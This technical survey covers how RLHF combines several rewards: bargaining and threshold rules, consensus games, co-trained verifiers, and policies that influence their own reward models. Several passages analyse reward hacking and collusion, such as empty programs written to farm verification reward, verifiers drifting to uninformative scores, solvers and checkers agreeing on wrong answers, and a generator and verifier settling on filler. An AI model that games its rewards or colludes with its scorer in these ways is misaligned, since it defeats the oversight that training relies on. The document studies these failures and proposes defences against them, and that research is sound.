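| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Simple | 2 | 9 |

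No style is best on both measures, so this is not a no-conflict game. All four styles are Pareto-optimal, since switching between any two raises one score and lowers the other. Pareto optimality rules out only the current policy, which "faithful" and "balanced" both improve on.

A developer can choose by giving accuracy a weight w and readability a weight 1 − w. "Simple" wins if w is below 0.4, "faithful" wins if w is between 0.4 and 0.8, and "literal" wins if w is above 0.8. "Balanced" never wins. A policy that used "faithful" for two thirds of its translations and "simple" for the rest would average 6 for accuracy and 6.33 for readability. Those averages are better than the scores for "balanced", although no single translation would be balanced.

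With a minimum threshold, the developer maximizes one score while requiring the other to reach a set level. Requiring a readability of at least 6 selects "balanced". But the usual formulation, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes for helpfulness and harm, applies the threshold only to the average score. A policy could reach an average readability of 6 by using "faithful" three quarters of the time and "simple" otherwise. Its average accuracy would be 6.5, but three quarters of its translations would be below the readability threshold. This would be a serious flaw if the threshold were for safety.

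Bargaining rules instead compare each outcome with a fallback, here the current policy. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines several of these rules. They exclude "literal" and "simple" because each makes one score worse than the fallback. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is 5 × 1 = 5 for "faithful" and 3 × 2 = 6 for "balanced", so it selects "balanced". The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain and also selects "balanced".

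Changing the units of a score can change the choice under some rules but not others. If the developer measured readability out of 100 instead of 10, an equally weighted sum would switch from "faithful" to "simple", and the egalitarian rule would switch from "balanced" to "faithful". The Nash solution would stay the same because every product would increase tenfold. This property, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists as scale invariance, is useful when reward models have arbitrary scales.

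But it doesn't make the Nash solution neutral. Garrido-Merchán considers two agents dividing a pie, one of whom is risk-averse. The other agent gets 66.7% of the pie under the Nash solution and 61.8% under the egalitarian rule. Choosing a bargaining rule therefore also means choosing whose gains count for more, as does choosing the fallback.

### The three approaches in training

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards, including all three approaches. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow checkable instructions. "Helpfulness" is the word count, capped at 150, and "conciseness" is the share of responses shorter than the running average length in training.

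| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
| Weight of 0.55 on helpfulness | 0.612 | 0.993 | 0.957 |
| Thresholds | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 |

The threshold method followed the most instructions but fell well short of its conciseness target of 0.85. It raises a goal's weight whenever that goal's average is below its target. At the learning rate used, a shortfall of 0.27 raises the weight by only 0.0027 per step, so slow adjustment may partly explain the miss.

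The bargaining method applies the Nash rule to each update rather than to the finished policy. It chooses weights that maximize the product of the goals' immediate gains. Here it did no better on average than equal weights, and it was also unreliable. Its helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.307 over three runs, compared with 0.032 for equal weights.

The results depended more on the model than on the method. When two Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics problems, most methods made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. One of these models ended at 35.9% accuracy when the three goals were weighted equally, compared with 53.5% when it was trained on accuracy alone. With a Qwen3 model of similar size, most methods improved performance on all three goals. The rewards were nearly all simple rules, so learned reward models might give different results.

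A weight may also have little effect if one goal is much easier than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, lowering the weight on response length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable.

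Thresholds for individual responses matter especially for safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO can reward a response that violates a safety rule if its other scores are high enough. If one of eight responses breaks the rule, its safety advantage is −2.65, but advantages of 0.7 on four other rewards outweigh that. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to secondary goals while the model generates text. It sets each threshold at the reward model score where responses usually meet people's requirements, such as −12 for harmlessness.

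When thresholds apply to averages, the order of normalization also matters. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that summing rewards before normalizing them distorts the weights meant to enforce the limits, while computing a separate advantage for each reward and then combining them preserves those weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual adjustable weights guarantee safety only on average over the policies produced during training. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies whenever the expected harm exceeds the limit.

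### Optimism about a neglected goal

The harmlessness score of −30.25 for giving out an address isn't the result of a mistake, so a learner that discounted it, as the team methods discount low rewards, would be disregarding harmlessness. Taking each response's highest score still selects the refusal in that example, by 15.13 to 9.63, but only because the harmlessness scores have a wide range. If the developer divided them by five, which leaves their ranking unchanged, the same method would select the address, by 9.63 to 3.03. If the tolerance for low scores faded during training, the policy would first learn to neglect a goal and then have to unlearn that.

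Optimism can still help with the policy's own mistakes, such as ambitious openings that it can't yet continue well, but the developer has to combine the scores before applying optimism. Suppose an opening leads half the time to an accuracy of 10 and a readability of 2, and otherwise to the reverse. Every response then has a total of 12, but a learner that kept the best accuracy and the best readability separately would value the opening at 20.

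## Reward models that are trained along with the policy

If the developer keeps training the reward model on the policy's responses, the two models adapt to each other and can settle into more than one equilibrium. Equilibrium selection then applies literally, which it does not when the reward model is frozen, because only the policy adapts. However, both models can do equally well on their training objectives in two equilibria that differ in the quality of the responses.

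### A game that pays for agreement

A language model can generate an answer to a question or judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two results often conflict. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, reconcile them by treating the two uses as players in a game, a generator and a discriminator. The generator is randomly instructed to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks one from a list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer but not the instruction, and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

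Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the candidates are Honolulu and Nairobi. The players always get 1 if both treat Honolulu as the correct answer, or if both treat Nairobi as the correct answer. No outcome gives either player more, so both conventions are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. Pareto-AC, which assumes the most helpful reply from a partner, would not favor the true convention over the false one.

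Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract from each player's payoff a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from its initial policy. The initial policies come from prompting the language model for a correct answer, an incorrect answer or a verdict. To find an equilibrium, each player tracks the average value Q(a) of each choice a against the other player's past policies. After t rounds, it chooses a with a probability proportional to

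exp{[Q(a) + λ log p₁(a)] / [1/(ηt) + λ]},

where p₁ is the initial policy and η is a learning rate. As t grows, this approaches p₁(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), the familiar solution to training under a KL penalty. With four candidates, the 5,000 rounds take about 0.2 seconds. The language model itself stays unchanged, and the procedure only ranks its answers.

### How strongly the anchor has to pull

The penalty's effect depends on its weight. Suppose each player initially follows the true convention 60% of the time. In equilibrium, both follow it with the same probability x, which satisfies

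x/(1 − x) = 1.5 × e^((2x − 1)/(2λ)).

At λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, this equation has stable solutions at about 99.5% and 1.1%, so the swapped convention is still an equilibrium. The players avoid it only because they start closer to the true one. The swapped equilibrium disappears once λ exceeds about 0.17, but a stronger anchor also reduces agreement on the truth, to 93% at λ = 0.2. If both players had initially favored Nairobi 60% of the time, the procedure at λ = 0.1 would have raised the probability of that wrong answer to 99.5%.

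The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model.

| Task and model size | Generator alone | Discriminator alone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, 7 billion | 47.3% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| Reading comprehension, 7 billion | 46.4% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects, 7 billion | 30.4% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Helpful, honest and harmless replies, 13 billion | 60.2% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

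On the science questions, the consensus also beat a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, which scored 56.0%. But most of the gain came from comparing each candidate's probability under the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, which alone reached 56.5% before the game began.

In the last row, the weaker generator pulled the consensus eight points below the discriminator. Lowering the generator's λ to 0.01 and raising the discriminator's to 1 restored accuracy to 70.6%. A developer who anchors both players must therefore decide which one to trust more.

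### Generators and verifiers that learn together

The Consensus Game changes only how a model's answers are ranked. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model both to write programs and to compare them. The reward for writing a program is 1 if it passes every test case and 0 otherwise. To compare two programs, the model gives each a score v between 0 and 1. The reward for each score is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and 0 otherwise, where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

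Without that cutoff, the verifier learned to give every program a score near 0.5. If a program is correct with probability p, a score of v earns an average reward of pv + (1 − p)(1 − v). When p is 0.5, every score earns 0.5, so the verifier gets as much reward for a score near 0.5 as for one near 0 or 1. The cutoff reduces the reward for a score of 0.5 to zero.

Another failure involves both roles, because the model can collapse into writing empty programs, which are easy to reject, if verification training includes pairs of wrong programs. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and its verdicts on real attempts earn 0.8 on average. If both rewards count equally, real attempts earn a total of 0.9, while empty programs earn 1, all from verification. The test cases alone don't prevent this, because the model also determines how hard its programs are to judge. Singh and colleagues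 therefore train verification only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that writes only empty programs earns nothing in either role.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of eight responses per problem, split equally between writing programs and verifying them. Compared with using all eight for writing, the equal split raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three sets of programming problems. Verifying the model's current programs also worked better than verifying programs the starting model had written in advance. They used no KL penalty, so the test cases were the main safeguard.

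Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *UnifiedPlayers*, do without an answer key. They train three copies of a model: one writes mathematics problems, one solves them with the help of Python, and one writes programs that check the solutions. The solver's reward is the share of checkers that accept its solution. If checkers earned a reward only for accepting solutions, accepting everything would maximize both rewards. Each checker instead earns

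0.4 × share of original solutions accepted + 0.5 × share of altered solutions rejected − 0.1 × similarity to other checkers.

A fixed program creates the altered solutions, for example by changing a number in the code, dropping a step or inserting a wrong final answer. Accepting every solution now earns at most 0.4 and rejecting every solution at most 0.5, while telling altered solutions from unaltered ones earns up to 0.9.

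With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system averaged 56.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for the best competing method. The average was 51.6% without the altered solutions and 52.9% with a checker that did not learn. The trained checkers distinguished original from altered solutions 84.2% of the time.

That last figure does not measure how well the checkers recognize correct solutions. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, an original solution may be wrong, and an altered copy of a correct solution may still be correct. As in the swapped-cities equilibrium, if the solver produced tidy but wrong solutions and the checkers accepted them while rejecting damaged copies, both would earn as much reward as they could by being right.

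The benchmark results show that the system did not end up there after three rounds of training. All three copies started from a competent model, which probably helped, but the KL penalty is a weak constraint. Its weight λ is only 0.001, and each round measures distance from the policy at the start of that round, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but sets no fixed limit on it. If the reward r stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, three rounds would multiply a response's initial probability by e^(3r/λ) before rescaling, the same as one round with a third of the penalty.

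### A policy's influence on its reward model

When a developer repeatedly retrains a reward model on the policy's responses, the policy influences its own later scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because it generates the responses, and the reward model is the follower because it is then retrained on new labels for them.

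A change in the policy affects its average score directly and also through the retrained reward model. Ordinary training ignores the second effect. Gauthier and colleagues prove that taking both into account is equivalent to ordinary training on the reward

r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters shift when retraining gives response y to prompt x slightly more weight, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the shift raises that average. The proof assumes that retraining has a unique best solution and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. In the paper's own neural-network simulation, the curvature condition failed at all 81 points checked.

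In practice, they approximate the extra term by a response's effect on its own score. If U is true quality and the reward model minimizes squared error, one training step with learning rate η changes the score r by about

−η(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the parameters. Adding a multiple of this change to the reward penalizes overrated responses and favors underrated ones. If the sensitivity is the same for every response, the corrected reward is r − c(r − U) for some constant c. Applied to Model 5 in the example table with c = 0.6, it gives "good" 5.6, "fools all" 5.4, "fools one" 5.2 and "plain" 5. "Good" comes first, even ahead of the response that fools every model, because the formula contains the true quality.

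A developer who doesn't know U has to obtain or estimate it. In the language-model experiment, the policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A frozen copy of it replaced human annotators, favoring responses to which it gave a higher probability per token. In each of 500 rounds, the policy trained on the best of eight candidates. Another model then compared the final policies on 817 questions that invite false answers.

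The version that used the frozen model's preferences in its correction won 63.2% of decided comparisons against ordinary retraining. Part of this gain may come from having better information when choosing among candidates. The frozen copy was also the starting model, so its preferences would tend to pull the policy back towards its initial behaviour. A version that estimated the error from recent changes in the reward model's scores won 54.6% of decided comparisons, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. All training used one random seed.

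In a simulation with a known measure of quality, ordinary retraining first approached the best response and then drifted away. Either using a larger reward network or keeping all past training data mostly prevented this drift. Both remedies may be simpler than having the policy anticipate retraining.

The exact extra term for anticipating the reward model's updates favors any response that moves the reward model towards higher scores, regardless of the response's quality. Outside labels make this safer, because retraining on an overrated response then tends to lower its score. The analysis does not resolve the case where a model judges itself and the policy and reward model share parameters.

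### Influence on a partner's learning

Anticipating another learner's update can help a team cooperate. In the stag hunt from the discussion of Pareto-AC, suppose players 1 and 2 choose A with probabilities p and q. Player 1's expected payoff is 3pq + q − 2p + 2, so its ordinary gradient with respect to p is 3q − 2. At p = q = 1/2 this is −0.5, which moves player 1 towards the safe action B.

Player 2 learns by the same rule, so a step of size α changes q to q + α(3p − 2). If player 1 takes this step into account, its gradient becomes

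3[q + α(3p − 2)] − 2 + 3α(3p + 1).

The last term is there because playing A more often encourages player 2 to do the same, which benefits player 1. At p = q = 1/2 the total is −0.5 + 6α, so player 1 moves towards A if α exceeds 1/12.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind. In its stag hunt, the method raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. Agents that anticipated only their own later updates showed no improvement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 8% to 32% when agents anticipated their partner's learning, and to 37% when they also anticipated their own.

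The extra term generally doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so keeping it can shift where learning settles. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore remove it after a warm-up period, much as a lenient learner reduces its tolerance. In the stag hunt, removing it made no detectable difference. The success rate was 42.5%, compared with 41.25% for a constant term. The evidence with neural networks was weak. In a cooking game, the median return was zero for every method, and a single run produced most of the apparent advantage.

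Their theory also requires the partner's response to point towards the desired equilibrium, which someone outside the game has to specify. When the partner is a reward model, the score alone can't determine which equilibrium is desired.

### Optimism about a scorer that learns

Tolerating a low score can make sense when reward models are retrained on outside labels, because retraining may correct it. If each round moves Model 5's scores halfway to the true quality, its score for "good" rises from 2 to 5 and then 6.5, as long as the policy keeps producing "good" for annotators to label. Its score for "fools one" falls from 10 to 6 and then 4, but distributed Q-learning would miss that correction because it never lowers a value.

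If Model 5 were trained on its own scores as labels, the 10 would never change. Rewarding a scorer for agreeing with the policy could be worse, since it would learn to approve whatever the policy kept writing. The following game, with invented payoffs, shows how optimism can select the worse outcome in that case. Both players receive the number in the cell, and filler has the higher payoff because it is easier to recognize than a real solution.

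| | Verifier approves real solutions | Verifier approves filler |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator writes real solutions** | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Generator writes filler** | 0 | 1 |

Agreement on filler and agreement on real solutions are both equilibria, and a method that seeks the highest payoff chooses filler. Suppose the developer checks a random 30% of responses and gives no reward for filler in that sample. The average reward for agreeing on filler is then 0.7, which is less than the reward for agreeing on real solutions. The check must be one that neither player can influence or predict. Filler is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0, but optimism about the partner now favors real solutions.

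The outcome also depends on the starting models. Without checks, a player gains by choosing real solutions only if its partner chooses them more than 56% of the time. Checks lower that threshold to 47%. Two models that both start at 52% would therefore drift towards filler without checks and towards real solutions with them. Even without checks, a strong enough anchor to the starting policies could prevent the drift towards filler, but it would also keep the models close to 52%.
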